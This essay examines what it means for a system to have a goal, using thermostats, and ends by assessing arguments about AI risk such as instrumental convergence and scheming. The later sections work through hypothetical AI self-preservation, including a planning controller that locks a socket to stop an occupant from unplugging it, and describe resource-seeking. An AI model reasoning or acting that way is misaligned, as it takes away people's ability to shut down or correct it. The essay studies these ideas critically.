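The method works like a series of bets. Suppose an old boiler lights on 80% of attempts. An experimenter gives the agent a goal it can satisfy in two ways. It can press a green button, after which the boiler must light at most k times in the next 100 attempts, or a red button, after which the boiler must light more than k times. If k is 60, red is the better choice, and if k is 95, green is. A perfect agent switches from red to green when k reaches 80. By offering the choice at different values of k, the experimenter can learn how reliable the boiler is without running it.

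A goal with 100 attempts has a depth of 201, so the formula limits the error to 0.04 for a perfect agent and 0.06 for one that succeeds half as often. With ten attempts, the limit for a perfect agent is 0.13. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives a working simulator of the agent's environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can become this versatile without learning a world model, whether or not its designers built one in.

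They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, these agents planned with an explicit model they had learned. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices, but only the proof supports the claim that agents without an explicit model must also acquire one.

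The result fails for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one-step agent's choices put no limit on any of the probabilities. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that is. If pressing a button makes a boiler more likely to light, the agent should press it, whether the boiler lights on 80% of presses or 2%. Where all actions work equally well, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability.

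A thermostat is in this position. It needs only the fact that heating warms the room more than not heating does, and its designer built that fact into its rule, which turns the heat on when the room is too cold rather than too warm. A thermostat also falls outside the main theorem because it accepts only one kind of goal, a target temperature. A user can change the target by turning the dial, but can't instruct the thermostat to warm the room twice and then let it cool.

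Two later papers relax the assumptions. Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and see only part of their environment, provided δ is below one half. But the extension defines goals in terms of the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that a perfect agent need not know the underlying world if goals concern only what the agent can observe. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of competence at every goal with good average performance over a set of test goals. Nayebi also finds that purely one-step goals require no accurate model, and connects this to the old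 difficulty with the 1970 theorem, that a constant response can be good enough for immediate control.

### Predicting the effects of actions not taken

"World model" is a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from predictive models of how an environment changes to video generators. But the results above support distinguishing a structure that matches a disturbance from a model that can predict the effects of actions the system has not taken.

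Suppose someone fits the room's window with a motor and wants to predict the effect of opening it on a 5-degree day. The integrator holds the value 0.50, which is the correction the room needs now, and the effect of opening the window can't be calculated from that number. A world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues gives the probability of each result for every action open to the agent, so a controller with one could keep the window shut on a cold day and open it on a hot one. Nayebi shows that competence at the test goals is enough to determine what would happen if the agent took an action, but not, in general, what would have happened on a particular past occasion if it had acted differently.

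The self-adjusting controller's estimate of the heater's strength is a small piece of such a model. An engineer who also knew how fast the room leaks heat could use that estimate to predict the effect of any heater setting, including ones the controller has never used. The controller itself does not compare settings by predicting their effects.

In far more capable systems, too, holding information does not imply using it. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem establishes that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a world model in every trained policy. The policy that went on collecting shields had learned only one task, and a system can do well at one task without being able to predict what its other possible actions would do.

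## The view that a thermostat wants nothing

Many people who say that a thermostat wants nothing mean that the room's temperature does not matter to it. This could be true even of a controller that held a great deal of information about the room and predicted the effects of its actions, and better measurements of the thermostat's behaviour would not change their view. Some of them argue that the goal belongs to the people who built the thermostat or set its dial. Others argue that nothing can be good or bad for a thermostat, or that only something that must act to go on existing can have goals. People often treat these arguments as one, but each depends on a different premise, and they do not all exclude the same systems.

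### Whose goal it is

A thermostat's dial is set to 20 because an occupant wants to be comfortable. A goal is derived if a thing has it only because of someone else's purposes, and original if it does not depend on anyone else's. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces a similar distinction to Aristotle and Kant. A knife gets its purpose from its maker or user, whereas an organism grows, repairs itself and reproduces through its own activity. Nahas thinks the cyberneticians had the order of explanation backwards when they modelled organisms on machines with feedback. A machine's parts have functions because they contribute to some agent's goal, so an account of machines has to start with agents.

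The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a more exact reason for denying that a thermostat acts on its own account. Suppose cold bends a metal strip, which closes a circuit and lights a furnace. *The Nature of Consciousness*, which summarises Dretske's theory, says that the furnace came on just then because the temperature dropped, and that cold turns the furnace on because the device was designed that way. The designer connected the strip to the furnace because the strip's bend carries information about the temperature. The information therefore gave the designer, not the thermostat, a reason to act.

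*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) sets out Dretske's theory, on which an output is an action only if it meets three conditions. First, an internal state of the system must correlate with a feature of its surroundings. Second, the system must have learned to produce the output when it is in that state. Third, it must have learned this partly because of the correlation. A bird that finds red pellets tasty, and so learns to peck at them, meets all three. The thermostat meets only the first, as does the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Nobody designed the gilia, so Dretske's reason for excluding it cannot be that its goal belongs to someone else.

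Dennett objected to Dretske that evolution or design might serve just as well as learning. Butlin mentions the reply that plants and thermostats would then count as agents, but finds it unsatisfying. Another reply is that an agent should have some independence from the information its designers put into it. Butlin thinks a full defence needs more than this, but grants Dretske the point to examine the rest of the theory.

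Requiring learning does not exclude every control loop either. The heat pump's added switch reverses the pump's commands whenever the room drifts too far from the set point, so the device recovers if someone crosses its wires. It stays with the setting that works partly because a low reading goes with a cold room. If choosing between two settings by trial and error counts as learning, the device meets Dretske's conditions. It finds the setting that works, but an engineer chose the 20 °C target and the size of the drift that trips the switch.

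Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, because they would also make AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, an agent. Patterns of activity inside AlexNet correlate with pictures of pandas, and it learned to output "panda" because of that correlation. But its outputs don't affect which picture it receives next. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system learns to produce an output because of what that output makes possible later.

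Reinforcement learning works in this way. In one common method, Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state. Suppose a game gives no points for picking up a shield, but a player with a shield can collect more apples. If the estimate for picking up the shield is 2, the best next action is worth 5 and γ is 0.9, the expression equals 0 + 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The system raises its estimate for picking up shields although the shield itself earned nothing.

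By this standard, the policy that went on collecting shields is an agent. It remains one after training stops, because its outputs still result from learning that was sensitive to what its actions led to. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, generally count only the training process as the agent. Suppose someone trains a second policy to copy the first, state by state. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its learning was never sensitive to the results of its actions. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. The policies' different histories may matter for explaining why each does what it does, but they make no difference to predicting what either will do next.

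The usual reply to the argument is that human aims also come from outside. Hunger came from evolution, and many ambitions came from parents and teachers. The biologist Ernst Mayr, whose views Nahas discusses, attributed the goal-directedness of organisms to a genetic program produced by natural selection. A defender of the argument can answer that natural selection has no purposes, so hunger can belong only to the hungry animal.

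That answer does not work for upbringing, because parents who want a doctor in the family may raise a child to become one, and the ambition can still become the child's own. A thermostat that came together by accident would not get its goal from anybody, but few people who deny that ordinary thermostats want anything would make an exception for it. A goal's origin therefore cannot be the whole difference between the doctor and the thermostat. A more obvious difference is that the doctor cares how things turn out.

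### Whether anything is good or bad for it

In a 1953 critique of cybernetics, Hans Jonas argued that sensing and movement are not enough for purpose, even when feedback connects them. An animal also has needs, and it hunts or flees because of them. It has to keep functioning to exist, as all organisms do, whereas a feedback machine still exists when it is idle. On this view, a torpedo that steers towards a ship has no concern of its own in reaching it.

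Bedau also thinks that the cyberneticians left out value, and explains more exactly what makes something good for a thing. The thing must have interests that don't depend on how anyone else values it, and whatever is good for it must promote those interests or be part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense, although the plant presumably has no attitude to water. The vortex in a draining bath would also disappear without water, but water isn't good for it, because a vortex has no interests. A thermostat seems to have no interests either.

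For Bedau, however, the benefit can go to something other than the system itself. He counts a steam engine with a governor as genuinely goal-directed because its self-regulation benefits the people who use the engine. Even the marble in the bowl can qualify, if people use it to test whether a surface is stable or if a similar structure forms part of an organ that keeps a creature balanced. The marble moves just as it did before, but it now belongs to a larger system with a goal. By the same reasoning, the heated room qualifies because it keeps its occupants warm. Bedau and Jonas agree that goals involve value, but only Jonas's version excludes the thermostat.

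A thermostat wired backwards is a good test of what value contributes. Suppose an installer wires the heated room's controller so that it gives positive feedback. On a 5-degree day, the room then ends up at 5 or 35 °C, depending on whether it starts below or above about 21 °C. After a small disturbance, it returns to the temperature it had reached. Judged by behaviour alone, the device has no fault and is directed at different temperatures from those the occupants intended.

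The dial does not settle the matter. On the −20 °C day, it showed the temperature the overloaded heater was failing to reach. In the backwards thermostat, the dial still reads 20 and the controller still measures its error from 20, but that number does not indicate whether the controller ought to move the room towards that temperature or away from it.

Now suppose a laundry installs an identical controller, wired the same way, in its drying room. The room stays unheated until a worker warms it to 22 °C with a portable heater. The controller then heats it to 35 °C and keeps it there until someone opens the doors long enough to cool it below 21 °C. This may be what the laundry's owner wants. The two devices are physically the same, so whatever makes the wiring a fault in one building and a design in the other must lie outside the devices.

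The first device could count as faulty for several reasons. Its installer meant it to keep a living room comfortable, and it does not. Bedau could add that a freezing room is bad for the people in it. Butlin discusses a further possibility, that a history of selection or learning can set a standard of correctness. Perhaps manufacturers keep making thermostats because they keep rooms steady, so one that does the opposite is faulty whether or not anyone suffers. However, an effect can explain why something persists without being its function, as when a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons everyone who tries to mend it.

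Tugby also wants a theory of functions to distinguish a part that malfunctions from one that never had the function. He explains a part's function by what it contributes to the system's goal, so the function of a thermostat's metal strip is to gauge temperature. On that approach, someone has to identify the backwards thermostat's goal before deciding whether its wiring is at fault.

Bedau's value criterion classifies the backwards thermostat correctly, but it is less reliable for identifying what a system is steering towards. Suppose an occupant knocks the dial of an ordinary thermostat to 28. The room becomes unpleasantly hot, which benefits nobody, yet the thermostat still corrects any departure from that temperature, and an engineer would find nothing broken. Similarly, a smoker looking for a cigarette is pursuing something harmful to the smoker. Bedau acknowledges that his proposal needs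 clarification and qualification, and he could reply that a goal-directed system only has to be of a kind that usually benefits someone. But the benefit would then no longer identify the particular outcome that a system is pursuing now.

### Having to act in order to exist

Jonas's remark that an organism must keep going became the basis of a theory of agency. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde say that a system is an agent only if it meets three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

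Individuality means the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A cell, by contrast, makes the membrane that encloses it and the chemical network that maintains the membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, being an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end.

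Interactional asymmetry means that the system itself changes how it interacts with its surroundings. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it are subject to the same physics on the way down, but the diver's muscles started the descent. Barandiaran and colleagues do not require the system to supply most of the energy. A gliding bird can let the wind carry it and steer with slight movements of its wings, so on their account it can be acting. Under the 1943 classification, such a bird was passive.

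Normativity means that the system's interactions can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A cell can fail to recover from a disturbance and die, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the laws of physics. The cell's precarious existence is supposed to explain why there is something it *ought* to do, whatever anyone thinks of it. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that an agent can also acquire norms that don't directly concern survival, through psychological or cultural forms of life that sustain themselves.

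The first four rows of the table give their own verdicts, and the last applies the conditions to the thermostat.

| System | Is it an individual? | Does it drive the interaction? | Is the norm its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container holds it together | No | No | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No, the tremor follows no norm | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother does | Yes | No |
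| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No, people decide what belongs to it | Arguably, by switching the heater | No, people chose the set point | No |

Abel and colleagues started from these conditions when they argued that agency depends on an arbitrary frame. The self-maintenance view can partly answer this argument, because a cell's membrane and its death are facts about the cell that no observer chose. But those facts don't settle whether making and maintaining oneself is what matters for having a goal, so that is still open to choice.

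*A Matter of Time* (2026) restates the organisational view with finer distinctions. It reserves "goal-directedness" for activity that tends to keep a system viable, and "agency" for systems that also adjust how they interact with their surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. Some goal-directed systems are therefore not agents. A thermostat has no goal of its own in either case, because a user or designer assigns its function. But the paper treats a purpose that comes from within as one sign among several, not as a test that separates every organism from every possible machine.

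Ranking systems by self-maintenance can also give the opposite order from ranking them by feedback. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, contrasts structures such as rocks, which last if nothing disturbs them, with structures such as hurricanes, which last only while energy flows through them and which help to sustain their own pattern. A thermostat can lie in a drawer for years and still work. A hurricane has no sensor or set point, but the way it persists is more like an organism than a thermostat. Barandiaran does not consider a tornado a full agent, so on his account helping to sustain oneself is not enough for full agency either.

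### A robot that recharges itself

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low seems to be an intermediate case. It has a control loop for its own charge, and if the loop fails, the robot stops working but still exists. Someone can carry it to the dock a month later and it will start cleaning again. A bacterium needs food to stay in existence, and nobody can revive it once it has starved and fallen apart.

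Barandiaran adds that robots need people to design them and keep them in existence. Dependence alone cannot disqualify the robot, because a kitten depends on its mother and a tapeworm on its host. The more relevant difference is that the kitten uses its mother's milk to grow its body, whereas the robot does not use electricity to make new motors and brushes.

Suppose, however, that the robot stores its map of the house on a chip that loses its contents when the power fails. A flat battery would then destroy the map, which the robot had preserved by recharging. It would be odd if this gave the robot a goal that it would lose when someone fitted a permanent memory. A defender could reply that the map is only a small part of the robot, and that recharging does nothing to produce the rest. That is reasonable, but it makes self-maintenance a matter of degree. Barandiaran and colleagues do not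 restrict their definition to living things, so robots that repaired and rebuilt one another might eventually meet it.

The robot also shows that a system can preserve itself as a means to another goal. It has to recharge because it cannot clean the floor with a flat battery. In the organisational view, a system has goals because it must maintain itself, whereas arguments about AI risk treat self-protection as an instrumental goal, one that serves the system's other goals. A system could therefore protect itself in the way those arguments describe without meeting Barandiaran's conditions.

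### Working against people without wanting to

Tugby, who counts thermostats as goal-directed, thinks the water cycle might well be goal-directed too. But he denies that every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent. He could therefore grant that a thermostat has no original purpose, no interests and no need to maintain itself, and still say that it has a goal. This is a very broad use of "goal", and anyone who objected to including the marble will probably object to including the water cycle. But separating goals from wants lets us ask which of them a system needs in order to work against people.

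A thermostat with its dial knocked to 28 °C resists, in a small way, the occupants' attempts to cool the room. On a 5 °C day, its proportional controller holds the room at 26.6 °C with the heater at 72%. If the occupants open a window slightly, so that the room loses heat a quarter faster, the controller raises the heater to 88% and the room settles at 26.2 °C. Had the heater stayed at 72%, the room would have cooled to 22.3 °C. The controller therefore reduces a drop of more than four degrees to about a third of a degree.

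The kinds of wanting that a thermostat lacks would not have made the room any hotter. The loop counteracts the occupants' efforts even though its goal is derived, its success benefits nobody, and it would survive just as well switched off. A more capable machine could steer events towards an outcome that benefited no one, and denying that it had a goal for that reason would not help the people in its way. The copied policy that Butlin excludes from agency would likewise act just as the original did.

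The accounts of wanting may still help explain how such conflicts arise. A system that learns from the effects of its actions can acquire aims nobody gave it, as the shield-collecting policy may have done. A machine that had to maintain itself would have a constant reason to compete with people for energy and materials. But a conflict can arise without either feature, as it did when someone's hand slipped on a dial.

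The occupants of the overheated room can stop the heating by switching off the heater at the wall. The thermostat cannot foresee this or prevent it. To prevent it, the thermostat would need to predict what the occupants were about to do and have some way of stopping them, and it could have both abilities without having interests of its own or a body that repaired itself.

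## The kind of goal that arguments about AI risk assume

The best-known argument that an AI system would resist shutdown begins with a robot whose only goal is to play chess (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it will rate any action that lets this happen very poorly and will try to stop the person. It will also try to get more computing power and keep its goal unchanged. Neither survival nor wealth is part of the goal, but both would help the robot play chess.

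*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) introduced the name "instrumental convergence" for the claim that intelligent agents with very different goals are likely to pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their present goals and gaining resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns, for example, to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, not because they feel an urge to file them.

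### Four premises

The argument needs at least four assumptions about the system:

1. It favours some states of the world over others.
2. It predicts how events, including its own actions, will affect those states.
3. It chooses its actions by their predicted effects.
4. Its possible actions include some that affect its own operation, such as stopping someone from switching it off.

Omohundro and Bostrom both assume a system that can make predictions. Omohundro's lecture concerns systems with at least some ability to model the future effects of their actions, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) state the assumption more explicitly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, where they write that a machine that makes paperclips has an incentive to protect itself, assuming it predicts that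 its destruction would leave the universe with fewer paperclips.

The thermostat arguably satisfies the first premise, since it has a set point. It fails the second and third because it responds only to the present temperature and makes no predictions. It fails the fourth because it can change only the heater's setting. The self-adjusting controller comes slightly closer because it estimates the heater's strength, but it doesn't choose its actions by prediction either.

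Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, states the argument as a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing no chess, then you should try not to be turned off. A similar conditional is true of a thermostat. If its goal is a room at 20 °C, and unplugging the heater means a cold room, then it should keep the heater plugged in. But the thermostat does nothing to keep the heater plugged in. The conditional states only what would serve a goal, and predicting what a system will do also requires the other three premises.

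Omohundro extends the drives to committees, insect hives and bacteria, but a bacterium probably does not foresee its own death. Evolution can explain its behaviour, because bacteria whose reactions happened to protect them left more descendants. Training may have done something similar for the policy that collected shields, which protected it from monsters. Selection, training and design can all make a system protect itself even if it predicts nothing. But such a system protects itself reliably only against dangers like those that shaped its behaviour, while a system that predicts could also respond to new ones.

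### The window and the plug

On a 5-degree day, the heated room has settled at 19.06 °C with the heater at 47%. In one case, someone then opens a window far enough to double the rate of heat loss. In the other, someone unplugs the heater, while the controller keeps running on its own power supply. At first, the room cools at the same rate in both cases, 2.8 degrees an hour, so the sensor gives the same readings.

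| Time since the event | Room with window open (°C) | Command to the heater | Room with heater unplugged (°C) | Command to the heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 19.06 | 47% | 19.06 | 47% |
| 10 minutes | 18.70 | 65% | 18.60 | 70% |
| 1 hour | 18.26 | 87% | 16.51 | 100% |
| 5 hours | 18.24 | 88% | 10.17 | 100% |

The controller responds to both events by calling for more heat. This prevents most of the seven-degree drop that the open window would otherwise cause, since the room would have cooled to about 12 °C if the heater had stayed at 47%. When the heater is unplugged, the command reaches full power after 24 minutes and stays there, but it has no effect and the room cools towards the outdoor temperature.

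The controller does nothing beforehand either. While the occupant reaches for the plug, the temperature and the command stay the same. No part of the loop detects or predicts the disconnection.

Correcting disturbances to a controlled variable is therefore different from protecting the loop that makes the corrections. A thermostat may keep a room at the set temperature through cold fronts, draughts and open windows, but this is no evidence that it would resist being unplugged, because unplugging it removes its means of correction.

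An engineer could make the heater's power connection a controlled variable. A second loop could measure the voltage at the heater and switch to a battery when the mains failed, much as a robot vacuum cleaner keeps itself charged. The heater would then keep working if it were unplugged, but not if the cable between it and the battery were cut.

### A controller that would lock the socket

A controller that satisfied all four premises could behave very differently. Suppose it can predict the room's temperature and the occupant's actions, and can lock and unlock the socket's cover. It loses one point for each hour the room spends one degree below 20 °C, two points for each hour at two degrees below, and so on, and nothing else affects its score.

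The occupant is about to unplug the heater for a ten-hour night. If the controller allows this, it loses 89 points by morning, but if it locks the cover, the room stays at 19.06 °C and it loses only 9. So it locks the cover, although nobody gave it the goal of staying connected. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes the chess robot making the same calculation when a roboticist reassures onlookers, "We can always unplug it!"

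How far ahead the controller plans matters a great deal. Over one minute, locking the cover would save it about 0.0004 of a point, and even a tiny penalty for using the lock would outweigh that. Bostrom accordingly applies the argument for self-preservation to goals that extend some way into the future. The available actions also matter. Without a lock or something similar, even a controller that plans far ahead could only warm the room in advance.

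A modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as it has no better use for them. A thermostat with an integral term stops changing its command when the error reaches zero, but a system with the same target temperature that maximised the *probability* that the room was at 20 °C could go on acquiring sensors and spare heaters.

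### Whether it would be worth the trouble

Even for a system that plans, some useful things may not be worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help people achieve many of their aims, but most don't try to become one because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail. A forecast that AI will seek power or resources depends on the claim that seeking them would be rational overall, which is harder to establish than the claim that they would be useful.

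According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a system deciding whether to seek power against people's wishes would have to weigh its chance of success, how much it values what it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be if it respected those wishes. It would also need to be able to plan and to care about outcomes over a long enough period.

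Suppose that an occupant who gets past the controller's lock is annoyed and takes the heater away for a week. Over that week, the controller loses 253 points if it lets the occupant unplug the heater for one night, 158 if it locks the cover and the lock works, and about 2,450 if the lock fails. Locking the cover is the better choice only if the controller estimates at least a 96% chance that the lock will work. A single-minded planner can therefore have good reason to leave the plug alone when people can respond. Carlsmith notes that this protection largely disappears if a system can take over easily and by many methods, because it then has little reason to expect failure.

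Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model of the resource part of the argument. Their agent uses resources to act in a world divided into regions, and it picks whichever feasible plan leads to the most valuable final state. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, but could gather resources there by a plan that yields at least as much as it uses, as solar panels eventually produce as much energy as it took to make them. Adding this plan can't make the agent's result worse, and it makes the result better whenever the agent's best plan elsewhere needs those resources. The agent could therefore take everything useful from a region even though it doesn't care what happens there.

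The model assumes an agent that picks the best of all the plans open to it. The thermostat's set point also takes no account of the neighbour's firewood, but none of the plans open to the thermostat involves fetching it.

Gallow reaches a less alarming result by asking which choices an agent would make if its desires were picked at random. Such an agent would be somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. For example, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by developing advanced technology first. But random desires are an odd sample, since they include many that nobody would build into a machine. A machine that has to keep a house warm for ten years has a much clearer reason to stay in working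 order than one with randomly picked desires.

### The twitching robot

Omohundro's lecture also supports the argument with a theorem from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and money travelling in circles between them. According to the theorem, an agent can avoid all such exploitation only if it behaves as though it maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove their own inconsistencies and so approach this ideal.

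The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that maximising expected utility does not imply danger, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. The robot perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it makes and 0 to every other sequence. Yet if its motors follow a random number generator, it will not gather resources to twitch more, or defend itself against someone who wants it to stop. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends the point to every object in the universe. It adds that when modelling something as a maximiser is a good idea, its behaviour will at least seem goal-directed to the person modelling it.

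The heated room's controller can likewise be described as perfectly maximising a function that rewards it for following its own rule. That description fits everything the controller does and gives no reason to expect it to stop anyone from unplugging it. A function that rewards a warm room and penalises heat use also fits its ordinary behaviour. But an observer who assumed that the controller maximised this second function with foresight would expect it to store some warmth before the occupant pulled the plug, which it doesn't do.

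In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah suggests that attributing a goal to a system should help predict what it will do in new circumstances. Two programs might play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by searching possible continuations and the other by looking up each position in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays well and the second loses to almost anyone. The prediction that an AI would resist shutdown is also about new circumstances, so it depends on the AI being more like the first program. The thermostat, with its one fixed rule, is more like the second.

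One defence of Omohundro's use of the theorem is that training rewards results, so it would weed out systems that valued twitching or running in circles. That seems plausible for many training methods. But this reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes is empirical, and does not come from the theorem alone.

### What the system has to be able to do

In 2020, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, tried to describe the relevant kind of goal-directedness by the kind of thinking that produces it. Ngo names six traits, each a matter of degree. The last column shows how they apply to the thermostat.

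| Trait | What it involves | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | None |
| Planning | Considering many possible courses of action, including long ones | None |
| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes | None, since it responds only to the present error |
| Scale | Taking account of effects over large distances and long times | None |
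| Coherence | Working as a unit towards the plan it judges best | No internal conflict, but no plan either |
| Flexibility | Adapting its plans as circumstances change | Changes its output but not its method |

Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of these traits, and that a satellite navigator, which routes drivers around traffic jams, is consequentialist to a limited extent. A system can also have some of the traits without the others. For example, an AI trained on descriptions of the world might model the world in great detail but leave itself out of the model. It could then plan well and still not recognize that someone about to unplug it was a threat to its plan.

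Ngo notes that a highly goal-directed AI might never seek power if its goal were to remain subordinate to people, so whether an AI seeks power depends on the content of its goal as well as on the traits listed above. Ngo also expects these traits to arise only if training selects for them, rather than whenever a system becomes intelligent enough. However, developers have a commercial reason to select for them, because people will want AI that can run long projects in a changing world.

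A system can plan without having a neatly written goal. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith contrasts two ways a system might be organised. In "clean" goal-directedness, the goal is separate from the system's general knowledge and reasoning, which could serve any other goal equally well. In "messy" goal-directedness, the pursuit of goals emerges from a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and the goals are hard to separate from the abilities.

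A thermostat's goal is clearly separate from the rest of its mechanism, since the target is a number on a dial. But the thermostat only uses that number in a single line of arithmetic, and it can't work out other ways to reach the target. People's goals are much less separate. Someone may not want a cookie until they pass the jar and find themselves reaching for one, yet the same person can plan a career or a robbery. A clearly separate goal is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the behaviour in the risk argument.

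However, a messy system's behaviour is harder to predict. Carlsmith mentions AlphaStar, a program that adapts to many situations in the video game StarCraft but is brittle in others. The policy that collected shields may be an even simpler set of habits. Carlsmith holds that arguments about instrumental goals require systems that actually reason strategically about how to get what they want. He considers confusion about goal-directedness one of the most likely ways the whole discussion of AI alignment could be misguided.

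### Wanting as a pattern of behaviour

In 2023 Nate Soares, who helped to build the model of resource-seeking, proposed saying that an AI "wants" an outcome, in a behaviourist sense, if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, however it works inside. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk that way if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky kept this usage in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "wanting" describes how a machine steers events, not how it feels.

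This sense of wanting is close to the mid-century philosophers' plasticity and persistence, and it has the same consequence for simple devices. The thermostat wants the room to be near 20 °C to a small extent, and the marble wants to be at the bottom of the bowl to an even smaller extent. Soares accepts that wanting in this sense is a matter of degree.

Soares argues that wanting and the ability to carry out long, difficult projects are more or less the same thing. Any long plan runs into problems that nobody listed beforehand, so a system that succeeds anyway must be good at noticing and getting past new kinds of obstacles, which include people trying to shut it down.

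Soares's inference is much stronger for a system that has to deal with unforeseen kinds of obstacle than for a thermostat. A thermostat overcomes endlessly many obstacles, if each outdoor temperature counts as one, but they are all of the same kind and it responds to them all in the same way. That response does nothing to prevent someone from unplugging it. In the other system, whatever ability lets it find a way round a cancelled flight or a bankrupt supplier might also let it find a way round an off switch.

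Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that the ability need not be tied to any one outcome. A system could be very good at working out which action would lead to the most of some quantity X, and just as good when asked about Y, without wanting either. If people kept asking such a system for the next step, it could guide a long project to success. Whether it also resisted interruption would depend on what training had led it to aim at, which might be only a good answer to the current question.

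### Harm from a machine that only does its job

Norbert Wiener gave a different warning in 1960, which does not assume that a machine plans or resists shutdown. In an article on automation in the journal *Science*, he considered machines that act too quickly or too irrevocably for people to step in before the damage is done. He wrote that anyone who starts such a machine should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the purpose they really desire. He recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier.

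The heated room can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a visitor who is used to Fahrenheit sets the dial to 68, meaning a comfortable 20 °C, but the thermostat works in Celsius. On a 5 °C day, the heater runs at full power but can only warm the room to 35 °C. With a heater four times as strong, the room passes 50 °C in under two hours and settles at about 67 °C, which would kill anyone who stayed in it. The controller follows the same rule in both cases and makes no predictions in either. The second room is more dangerous only because the stronger heater lets the controller get closer to the wrong target.

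A loop can also counteract people's attempts to correct it. Boeing's MCAS flight-control software, acting on false readings from a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed an aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats losses like these as real losses of control. It defines being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and AI far below superintelligence can cause this. The visitor in the overheated room has lost control of the temperature in this sense, even though the thermostat would respond at once if someone turned the dial back.

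In Wiener's account, then, harm comes from people's ignorance or slowness, whereas in Omohundro's it comes from a system's own efforts to stay in operation. These dangers call for different precautions. To guard against an overheated room, people can check the units, fit a weaker heater, install an alarm and keep the plug within reach. An accessible plug is much less reliable protection against a controller that can predict when someone will reach for it.

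One machine can also combine the two routes. If the planning controller with the lock misread 68 in the same way, it would lose points for every hour the room spent below 68 °C. With the heater unplugged on a 5 °C day, it would eventually lose 63 points an hour instead of 15, so the mistaken target would also give it a stronger reason to lock the socket.

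## What changes when a language model is placed in the loop

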